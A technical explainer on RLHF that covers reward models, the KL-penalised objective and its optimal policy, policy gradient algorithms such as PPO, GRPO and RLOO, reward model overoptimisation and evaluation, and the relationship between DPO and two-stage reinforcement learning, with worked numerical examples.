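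Inverse reinforcement learning, a more distinct alternative, infers a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour, usually from demonstrations of a task. Choosing between two responses can count as behaviour too. The Bradley–Terry formula, which Siththaranjan and colleagues note is also called the Boltzmann-rational model, then describes how the labeller's rewards lead to choices. The inference is simpler than from demonstrations of driving or walking, because a single choice between two options involves no planning over later steps. Christiano and colleagues accept both descriptions. They fit the reward function by supervised learning, but say their work could be seen as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the human can only state preferences.

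## How does the reward model's score change the language model?

Once developers have trained a reward model, they freeze it and use its scores to adjust the policy, making high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This step is reinforcement learning by all four tests. Developers trained the reward model to predict labellers' choices, but here they use it to train the policy, so more accurate predictions don't always lead to a better policy.

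### The objective

The reward model learned from ordinary responses, and its scores for unusual text can be badly wrong. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, warn that a policy trained on the score alone becomes less coherent. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage:

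J(π) = average score − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average covers prompts from a dataset and responses from the policy. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for one prompt is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the sum over all responses y of π(y | x) × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The divergence is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. The number β sets the size of the penalty for a given amount of divergence.

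Suppose the reference model writes each of the four responses A, B, C and D a quarter of the time, and their scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. Its average score is 0.5. A policy that always wrote A would score 2, but its divergence from the reference model would be log 4 = 1.386. With β = 1, its objective would be 0.614, only slightly better than the 0.5 from leaving the model unchanged. The best policy writes A more than a quarter of the time, but not always.

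### The policy that maximises it

The best policy has an exact formula:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) both give the short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives

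r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this for the score in the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique best policy.

| | A | B | C | D | Average score | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
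| Reference model | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Best policy, β = 2 | 0.455 | 0.276 | 0.167 | 0.102 | 1.08 | 0.14 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 | 1.49 | 0.44 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.865 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 1.84 | 0.93 |

In this example, when β = 1, the policy produces each response with the same probability that a labeller ranks it first under the Plackett–Luce model. A smaller β makes the policy favour the highest-scoring response more strongly than labellers do.

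Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt does not change the best policy, because the constant also appears in Z(x) and cancels. The arbitrary level of the scores is therefore harmless here. The differences between scores do affect the best policy. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so β is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the scores are.

The best policy depends as much on the reference model as on the scores. If the reference model wrote A only 1% of the time and each of the others 33% of the time, the best policy at β = 1 would write A 5% of the time and B 63% of the time, even though A has the highest score. If the reference model never writes a response, the best policy never does either.

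*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the reference model as a prior belief and the score as evidence, which makes π\* the updated belief. Training then moves the policy π toward a target distribution, as supervised fine-tuning does, but with the divergence reversed. Supervised fine-tuning reduces KL(target ‖ π), an average over target responses that somebody has supplied, whereas this stage reduces KL(π ‖ π\*), an average over the policy's own responses. No dataset of responses drawn from π\* is available, and computing Z(x) exactly would require scoring every possible response.

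### The policy gradient

Leaving the penalty aside for a moment, the average score for a prompt is the sum of π(y | x) × r(x, y) over all responses. The reward model is frozen, so a change in the policy's parameters affects only the probabilities. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which gives

∇(average score) = the sum over all responses of π(y | x) × r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

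This is again an average over the policy's own responses. A program can estimate it by sampling a few responses, scoring them, and averaging r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x).

With the penalty included, the score in this formula becomes

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

At the best policy for β = 1, R is 1.054 for all four responses. Response A, for example, has a score of 2 and a penalty of log(0.644 / 0.25) = 0.946, so its R is 2 − 0.946 = 1.054. Because R is the same for every response, the average update is zero.

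The gradient for supervised fine-tuning has the same form:

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the prompt | Dataset | Dataset |
| Source of the response | A person, or another fixed source | The current policy |
| Weight | 1 | Score minus penalty, usually compared with a baseline |
| Direction | ∇ log π(y \| x) | ∇ log π(y \| x) |

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model for mathematics, compares several training methods by where each gets its responses and what coefficient multiplies the gradient.

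If a policy trained on its own responses with a weight of 1 for each, the average update would be zero. The probabilities of all responses always add up to 1, so training on each response in proportion to how often it appears has no net effect on average. All the information in the policy gradient therefore comes from the weights on the responses, whereas in supervised fine-tuning it comes from somebody's choice of target response.

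Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF both use ∇ log π(y | x), which is the same sum over tokens in each. The formulas therefore don't support a sharp division between them, although Lambert's RLHF Book describes supervised fine-tuning as updating individual tokens and RLHF as updating whole responses. The formulas do support another difference the book points out, that RLHF shows the model which responses to avoid, because only the policy gradient uses negative weights.

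### How the algorithms compute the weight

Adding 100 to every score would change the example's weights to 102, 101, 100 and 99. The average update would stay the same, but an update from a single response would strongly raise that response's probability, even if it was D. Most algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from the score. This doesn't change the average update, for the same reason that equal weights cancel out, but it makes individual updates much less noisy.

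REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, can use a running average of past rewards as its baseline. But typical scores can differ from prompt to prompt, and an average over many prompts can't correct for that. Two newer methods compare several sampled responses to the same prompt. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average score of the other responses from each response's score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

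Suppose that a program samples each of the four responses once, before the policy has moved away from the reference model, so that the penalty is still zero:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| REINFORCE, running average of 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| RLOO | 2 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −2 |
| GRPO | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

These weights depend on the policy's other outputs. If the improved policy produces A three times and B once, the group average is 1.75 and B is 0.75 below it. Training now makes B less probable, although its score and its place in the human ranking have not changed.

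PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, calculates a separate weight for each token. It trains a value network to predict the final reward from the prompt and the tokens so far. A token gets a positive weight if the outcome looks better after that token than the value network predicted before it. PPO also uses clipping to limit how far repeated updates on the same responses can change a token's probability. It typically has to keep four networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network.

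GRPO gives every token in a response the same weight and needs no value network. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question and used GRPO to raise the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%.

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that PPO's safeguards against large, noisy updates, such as clipping, are mostly unnecessary for language models. Algorithms that start from a random policy need these safeguards, but a fine-tuned language model already assigns most of its probability to sensible text. In their experiments, clipping affected less than 5% of each batch on average, and removing it did no harm. Simpler policy gradient methods, which treat each response as a single action, as in a contextual bandit, beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points in win rate.

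### The four tests

The score rates the policy's response without identifying a correct one. The policy also learns from responses it produces itself, and these change with every update. The prompts usually come from a fixed file, and PPO may reuse a batch of responses for a few updates, but training soon needs new responses. Training aims to maximise a reward minus a penalty. On every test, this step therefore matches the contextual bandit rather than fine-tuning on demonstrations.

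The developers built the reward model, so they can compute the score of any response, whereas a gambler can't look inside a slot machine. But there are far too many possible responses to score them all, so the algorithm still has to find good ones by sampling. As in a bandit problem, it can also settle too early on an option that is merely decent.

### When the score goes up and quality goes down

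Researchers usually judge a supervised model by its accuracy on held-out examples, which come from the same source as its training data. This works if the model will be used on similar examples. But here, the language model is trained to raise the reward model's score, so its responses shift towards those that the reward model overrates.

A reward model's error on a rare response can make the best policy worse than the reference model. Suppose that the reference model writes a fifth response, E, once in a thousand responses, that the reward model gives E a score of 8 when it deserves −1, and that the other scores are correct. Only about 0.2% of random pairs from the reference model contain E, so the reward model orders at least 99.8% of pairs of different responses correctly. Yet the best policy at β = 1 writes E 51% of the time. Its average score is 4.81 according to the reward model, but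 its true average is 0.22, below the reference model's 0.50. At β = 2, the best policy writes E only 3.5% of the time, and its true average is 1.01.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of this effect, which they call overoptimisation. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90% of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score. They did this with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and picks the response with the highest proxy score from n samples.

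The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the gold score's gain:

- best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a / (2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it held up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that don't train a separate reward model.

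Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than chance. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same held-out loss perform equally well under optimisation, whatever their size and amount of data. So held-out loss, the usual supervised measure, may be quite informative for comparing reward models built in the same way.

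The KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early. For a given divergence, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Random errors alone can't easily explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any rise in the proxy score would then come from the gold score and half from noise, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. A fall suggests errors more like E, where the reward model is especially wrong about the responses it scores highest.

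Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how far to optimise for a given amount of data. In their theoretical model, the largest possible gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence allowed. K should therefore grow only with log M.

Aouad and colleagues tested this using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The square root of log M fitted the peak gold score closely (R² of 0.97 to 0.99), and still fitted fairly well when a third of the labels were flipped. If the gain were proportional to it, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%. However, they selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy.

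### Accurate scores that are too close together

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores. Suppose it gives A, B, C and D scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01. The order is perfect, but the best policy at β = 1 writes A only 25.4% of the time. The gradient is also a hundred times smaller than with the original scores.

Reward variance measures how widely the scores of the policy's own responses are spread. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance. If the variance falls to a thousandth, the minimum time becomes ten times as long. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore lead to slower improvement than a very inaccurate one.

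Multiplying the scores by 100 would solve the problem in the example, so Razin and colleagues first put all their reward models on a common scale. Even then, a reward model can separate responses well in general but give nearly equal scores to the ones a particular policy writes.

For their main experiment, they used a public reward model as the ground truth and trained five others on its labels. The training sets ranged from entirely the policy's own responses to entirely responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. They also made a version of the ground truth that ranked responses in the same order but gave them scores that were closer together. The table leaves out two of the mixtures.

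| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth with less separation | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy using RLOO with each reward model. After one pass through the prompts, reward variance correlated with the gain in true reward at 0.83. Accuracy correlated negatively with that gain, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's responses and −0.51 when measured on UltraFeedback. The perfectly accurate model with poorly separated scores did worse than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes, the ground-truth reward also worked less well than one of the reward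 models imitating it.

These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation isn't a general rule. Accuracy still mattered. An average of accuracy and variance predicted the gain better than variance alone (0.94). With longer training, the imperfect reward models stopped helping sooner, and the true reward sometimes fell.

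The table also shows that a reward model can be less accurate on the policy's outputs than on held-out pairs from its training dataset. The reward model trained on UltraFeedback was right on 76.2% of that dataset's pairs but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy it had to score. In a second experiment, with four public reward models and several policies, the best reward model differed from one policy to another, so no single accuracy ranking could have predicted the best one for every policy.

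### What benchmarks can predict

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested a benchmark against both ways of using a reward model. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model must score the one correct response above three wrong ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The prompts cover areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety.

The benchmark predicted results well for best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from tasks such as mathematics and coding. The correlation between benchmark score and task performance was 0.87. This fits a proof by Razin and colleagues that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, because picking the top response depends only on the order of the scores, not their spacing.

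The benchmark was much less informative for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy with 17 different reward models. Poor reward models gave poor policies, but above a certain level the benchmark score made little difference. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all gave policies roughly as good as one trained by direct preference optimisation.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse. They were built on a different model from the policy, or trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the highest-scoring one. They consider accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good results.

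Scores on other benchmarks can also fail to predict how good the resulting language model is. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models suit individual users, and reports that its scores track the language model's quality more closely than other benchmarks' scores do, for both best-of-n and PPO.

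### Which mistakes matter

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines how different reward model errors affect training. Many are harmless. If a bad response gets a score that is too high but still below the policy's average, training will generally make it less probable anyway. Errors on responses that the policy almost never writes also have little effect within a limited training time. So in the example with E, although the best policy writes E half the time, a policy that starts out writing it very rarely may not reach that rate before training stops.

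Some errors even help. Suppose that a policy writes a mediocre response 30% of the time and an excellent one 1% of the time, and otherwise writes bad ones, with true rewards of 0.8, 1 and −1 (the probabilities are invented). The average reward is −0.44. In a simple policy with one adjustable number per response, the push on each number is the response's probability times its lead over the average:

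- mediocre: 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372
- excellent: 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014

The probability of the mediocre response grows much faster and soon makes up most of the total. The average reward is then close to 0.8, only slightly below the excellent response's reward, so the probability of the excellent response grows slowly. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long. The policy would reach the excellent response sooner if the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre one a low score.

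Researchers revised the accuracy measure so that it doesn't count a wrong order as an error if the worse responses score below the language model's average. They tested it by training four language models with 13 reward models each, treating another reward model's scores as the true reward. The revised measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But no version of accuracy reached a correlation of 0.4 with that gain, and some correlations were negative.

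*R-Align* (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out a verdict instead of returning a score. It found that a reward model's share of correct verdicts only weakly predicted the quality of the policies trained with it. A measure based on both the verdicts and the reasoning behind them had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality on one dataset. A reward model that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason may fail once the policy's responses change.

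Raychev, Lile and Rafailov compared judges that reason before choosing the better of two stories with judges that answer immediately (*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, 2026). They trained the reasoning judges with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, by rewarding correct verdicts, and trained the others with supervised fine-tuning. Training a reward model is therefore not always supervised learning, even when the labels contain the correct verdict.

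A larger model provided the labels and rated the final stories. The policies learned through direct preference optimisation on newly sampled pairs. At every size tested, the reasoning judges agreed with the larger model more often than the immediate judges did, but in seven of eight matched comparisons the policy trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak rating. One reasoning judge also led to a better policy when it was 79.2% accurate than later in its training, when it was 82.3% accurate.

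The evidence for immediate judges in particular is weaker than it looks. The larger model, like the immediate judges, answered without reasoning, so it may have shared their preferences. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the immediate judge's policy 42 times, which is close to chance. In one setting where the immediate judge produced the higher-rated policy, 94% of that policy's stories opened with the same line.

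## Can a supervised loss replace the reinforcement learning step?

A supervised loss can largely replace the reinforcement learning step. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on labelled comparisons with a classification loss, and in theory it can reach the same policy as training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning. In practice, developers usually get better results when a separate reward model scores new responses from the policy. They can still update the policy with the DPO loss, so the reward model and the new responses are harder to replace than the reinforcement learning algorithm.

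### From the best policy to a loss

The derivation begins with the earlier formula for a response's score in terms of the best policy under the KL penalty:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is impractical to compute, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this to cancel it:

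r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log(π\*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π\*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

In the earlier example with four responses and β = 1, the best policy wrote A 64.4% of the time and B 23.7%, while the reference model wrote each 25% of the time. The logarithm of the best policy's probability divided by the reference model's is 0.946 for A and −0.054 for B. Both values are below the true scores, 2 for A and 1 for B, by the same amount, log Z(x) = 1.054, so the difference between them is still 1.

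Reinforcement learning starts with the scores and searches for the best policy. DPO starts with a policy and treats β log(π / π_ref) as its score, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. Training adjusts the policy until these scores predict the labellers' choices:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

This loss is the reward model's pairwise loss with a different score. Each step needs only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to two stored responses, so there is no separate reward model to train and the policy doesn't generate text during training.

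Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the change of score doesn't limit which preferences the method can learn, provided the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. For any reward function, exactly one policy has an implicit reward that differs from that function only by a constant for each prompt. However, the proof allows any policy, and a real network can't represent every policy.

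The same substitution extends DPO to whole rankings. The implicit reward serves as each response's score in the Plackett–Luce loss, and β log Z(x) cancels here too. Suppose β = 0.1 and three ranked responses have log-probability ratios, log(π / π_ref), of +2, 0 and −3. Their scores are 0.2, 0 and −0.3, the ranking has a probability of 0.412 × 0.574 = 0.237, and the loss is 1.440. Before training, when the policy still equals the reference model, all six orders are equally likely and the loss is 1.792.

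### A preferred response can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-probability ratios. The table compares it with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response, for β = 0.1 and a policy that started as a copy of the reference model.

| | Ratio, preferred | Ratio, rejected | Margin | DPO loss | Change in fine-tuning loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
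| Preferred response rises | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | −2 |
| Both responses fall | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.474 | +1 |

The DPO loss can be the same whether the preferred response becomes about seven times as likely as before or only 37% as likely, provided the rejected response also becomes less likely in the second case. The probability lost by both responses must then have gone to other responses, which don't appear in this loss. The supervised fine-tuning loss would increase if the preferred response became less likely.

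The update weights differ too. A DPO step moves the parameters in the direction

β(1 − p) × (∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x))

where p is the probability that the policy's implicit reward gives to the labeller's choice. At a margin of 0.5, p is 0.622, so the preferred response has a weight of +0.038 and the rejected one −0.038. Supervised fine-tuning gives its target a weight of 1 throughout and never pushes any response down directly. In DPO the weights shrink as the policy learns to predict the label. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this shrinking factor could make the language model degenerate.

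Each DPO step pushes the preferred response's probability up and the rejected response's down, but both probabilities depend on the same parameters. If the two responses share much of their wording, lowering the probability of the rejected one can also lower that of the preferred one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2024 in which DPO often left even preferred responses with a probability near zero.

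The policy can also keep favouring the rejected response. Suppose the preferred response's true score is higher by 1, β is 0.1, and the reference model makes the rejected response exp(12) times as likely as the preferred one. (Log-probabilities add up over hundreds of tokens, so such gaps are possible.) The best policy for RLHF shifts the log-ratio by 1 / 0.1 = 10 towards the preferred response, which still leaves the rejected response about seven times as likely. If labellers disagree in the proportions that Bradley–Terry predicts, the same policy minimises the DPO loss. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF have different objectives in such cases, but they treat every label as certain, which means the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. A smaller β reduces the reference model's influence. For their own family of ranked losses, Haldar and colleagues prove that, under some conditions,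 a small enough β puts the policy's probabilities in the right order.

Responses that nobody compared are a bigger problem. Suppose that people compare only A and B, 73.1% of them choose A, and β = 1. If the reference model writes A and B equally often, any policy that makes A 2.718 times as likely as B minimizes the DPO loss, whether it writes C or D a combined 12% of the time or 90% of the time. Once a reward model has scored C and D, only one policy is best. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a theorem that every RLHF solution is also a DPO solution, but that DPO has others too. However, the reward model's scores for C and D are guesses based on other comparisons, since it has no labels for them either.

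By the four tests, DPO on a fixed file of human comparisons is supervised learning. Each label gives the correct answer about which response the person chose, the data stays the same, and training aims to match the labels. Unusually, under the assumptions of the derivation, the policy that best matches the labels also maximises the score minus the KL penalty.

### The first tests of DPO

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. For Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. When people compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 26%. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone gave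 no significant improvement, so DPO learned something useful from the rejected ones.

The PPO results may understate what the method can do. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, attribute DPO's wins to a weak reward model. This can't fully explain them, because PPO also did worse than DPO in a separate test on writing positive film reviews, even when it used the true reward. No policy can beat the best policy for the true reward, so PPO must have failed to find the best policy.

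Later comparisons mostly favoured the two-stage route. Swamy and colleagues cite several from 2024, by academics, companies and open-source developers, in which online training with a reward model beat purely offline methods. This is puzzling because they also prove that both routes should lead to the same policy under idealised conditions.

### When both routes lead to the same policy

The main assumption is that the reward model and the policy are equally expressive. Any scoring function the reward network can produce must be the log-probability of some policy the language model can represent, and vice versa. Another assumption is that training finds the exact optimum at every stage.

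The simpler of the two theorems has no reference model and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness. Both routes start by minimising the same loss on the same comparisons over the same set of functions, so they find the same function. The direct route treats this function as the log-probability of a policy and stops there. The two-stage route treats it as a score, then uses reinforcement learning to find the policy whose probabilities are proportional to exp(score). Since the score equals the direct policy's log-probability, exp(score) is that policy's probability, and reinforcement learning finds the same policy.

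The other theorem includes the reference model and covers DPO itself. It also assumes that the language model can represent the policies that an unrestricted search would find, both with and without the reference model. Neither theorem requires much data or good coverage, so even with only ten comparisons, both routes would reach the same policy and make the same mistakes.

Real reward models and policies often aren't equally expressive. InstructGPT's largest policy, for instance, had about 30 times as many parameters as its reward model. Shi and colleagues work out which route wins with unlimited data when one of the networks is too limited:

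| | Reward model can represent the true scores | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best policy | Same result | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot | Two-stage route is at least as good | Either can win |

If the policy is too limited, the two-stage route still finds the best policy the network can represent, but DPO finds the one that best predicts the comparisons, which may be different. Taking new samples for DPO doesn't fix this. If the reward model is too limited, its errors carry over into the policy, and DPO avoids them by skipping that stage. If both are too limited but equally expressive, the two-stage route and offline DPO give the same result, and online DPO can beat both.

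Small experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model were consistent with this. When Shi and colleagues froze half of the policy's layers, the two-stage method did better than online DPO. When they trained the whole policy but only a small part of the reward model, DPO did better.

### New samples contain no new human judgements

Swamy and colleagues argue that a reward model adds no information about what people want, even though it can score any number of new responses. If labellers have compared 1,000 pairs, a reward model trained on them might score a million responses, but all of those scores follow from the same 1,000 labels and the network's starting parameters, and DPO can use both too. This is an example of the data processing inequality, a principle in information theory which states that processing data can lose information about its source but can't create any.

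Finding the best policy for a fixed reward model doesn't strictly require new samples. In principle, one could compute that policy by working backwards from every complete response, though this isn't practical.

Swamy and colleagues prove a related result for SPIN, a method that treats a human-written response as the winner and the model's own response as the loser. With a linear loss, SPIN's average update is the same as that of supervised fine-tuning, because the model's own responses all have equal weight and their effects cancel out on average.

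This argument applies only when the reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO. New responses do add information if people label them, as in Ziegler and colleagues' test of fresh labels. The argument also concerns only how much information the data contains, not how easily a network can learn from it.

### A controlled comparison

Swamy and colleagues tested whether theory and practice disagree by training Pythia models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. They used about 93,000 human comparisons to train both a DPO policy and a reward model, starting each from the same supervised fine-tuned model. For the online version, a policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries formed a new preference pair.

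They also trained on these new pairs with DPO, using the same settings, so that only the data differed between the two versions. The new version is only loosely "online", because they drew all the samples in one batch from the starting policy instead of sampling throughout training.

The online version still won, with a win rate consistently 10 to 12 percentage points higher across runs with different amounts of data. Both versions took the same number of training steps. GPT-4o judged the summaries on 600 prompts, and the researchers repeated each training run with three random seeds. Online training also improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO, and improved it more than a second pass through the original comparisons did. The researchers also found the improvement without GPT-4o, by measuring how well the policy fitted the human comparisons, with a penalty for moving away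 from the reference model.

Neither version used PPO or any other policy gradient algorithm, so the result supports using a reward model and new responses but is not evidence against updating the policy with a supervised loss.

### Five explanations that fall short

Swamy and colleagues consider six explanations for the gap. The simplest is that feedback is more useful when it is on responses the policy is likely to write. Tang, Guo and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2024 after ruling out other explanations. Swamy and colleagues reply that the reward model's feedback comes from the old comparisons, so it isn't clear how it could help. They did not test this argument directly.

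Another explanation is that offline training doesn't control what happens to responses outside the data, such as C and D in the example above. Song, Swamy and colleagues proved in 2024 that offline methods need comparisons covering a wider range of responses for this reason. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but doubt that it fully explains it. Adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO doesn't fully close the gap, and SimPO, an offline method with no reference model, does well on several benchmarks. Their own online and offline runs used the same kind of regularisation.

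Even redundant samples might make training easier, just as a Sudoku gets easier as squares are filled in, although the printed numbers already determine the solution. To test this, the researchers took extra prompts from the fine-tuning dataset and used the reward model to rank responses to them. This nearly tripled the online training set but barely improved the win rate.

A reward model might also make better use of varied data than a policy can. The human comparisons covered summaries from many different models, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which the fine-tuned model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. Online training still improved the DPO policy, but when it started from the fine-tuned model, it only matched offline DPO. They expected this match, because the reward model was only relabelling the kind of summaries that GPT-4o had already judged. The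 result suggests that part of the original gap arose because the human comparisons included other models' summaries, although the labels also now came from GPT-4o instead of humans.

The fifth explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. The researchers compared three ways of scoring a summary: an ordinary reward model, a policy's log-probability, and DPO's implicit reward. The ordinary reward model predicted held-out human choices best and DPO's implicit reward worst. The order was the same when each method picked the best of many new summaries. Reward models therefore do generalise better, but this doesn't explain why they were already ahead on familiar data.

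### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Suppose a good summary has to mention a deadline. A reward model can check for this once the summary is finished, but a policy has to choose one token at a time, and each choice depends on which endings are still possible and how good they would be. The policy's token probabilities therefore encode a Q-function, the reinforcement learning term for the value of each next action given everything that could follow.

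The reward model and the policy use nearly the same network, so both could learn equally complicated functions. But large networks tend to learn simple functions from less data than complicated ones. If people's preferences follow a fairly simple rule, the reward model can learn it from limited comparisons. The reinforcement learning stage then searches only policies that are best for some simple rule, while offline DPO searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if the reinforcement learning stage is exact and the resulting policy's implicit reward is also simple, the two-stage method finds the policy in this smaller set that best fits the comparisons.

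They looked for evidence that could contradict this account:

- **Small judges.** Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as reward models of the same size, and much larger ones did no better. This fits the idea that summaries are easier to judge than to write.
- **Two-word summaries.** With so little to write, writing should be hardly any harder than judging. Online training improved the win rate by about 1 percentage point at most.
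- **Word overlap as the reward.** They replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a metric that measures how much of a human-written summary appears in the same order in the model's summary. A perfect judge would need to know the human summary, and could then simply copy it. Online training gave no improvement.
- **Less data.** The gap stayed roughly constant as they reduced the number of comparisons. The account predicts that it should disappear with unlimited data, which this experiment could not test.

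The two tests in which the gap disappeared have other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better, and the coverage explanation would also predict a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model was given only the post and the model's summary, so it may have predicted the metric poorly. A poor reward model would remove the advantage of online training under almost any explanation. In the earlier result with narrower data, online training from the fine-tuned model had no advantage over offline DPO, which fits this explanation poorly because summaries should still have been easier to judge than to write. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

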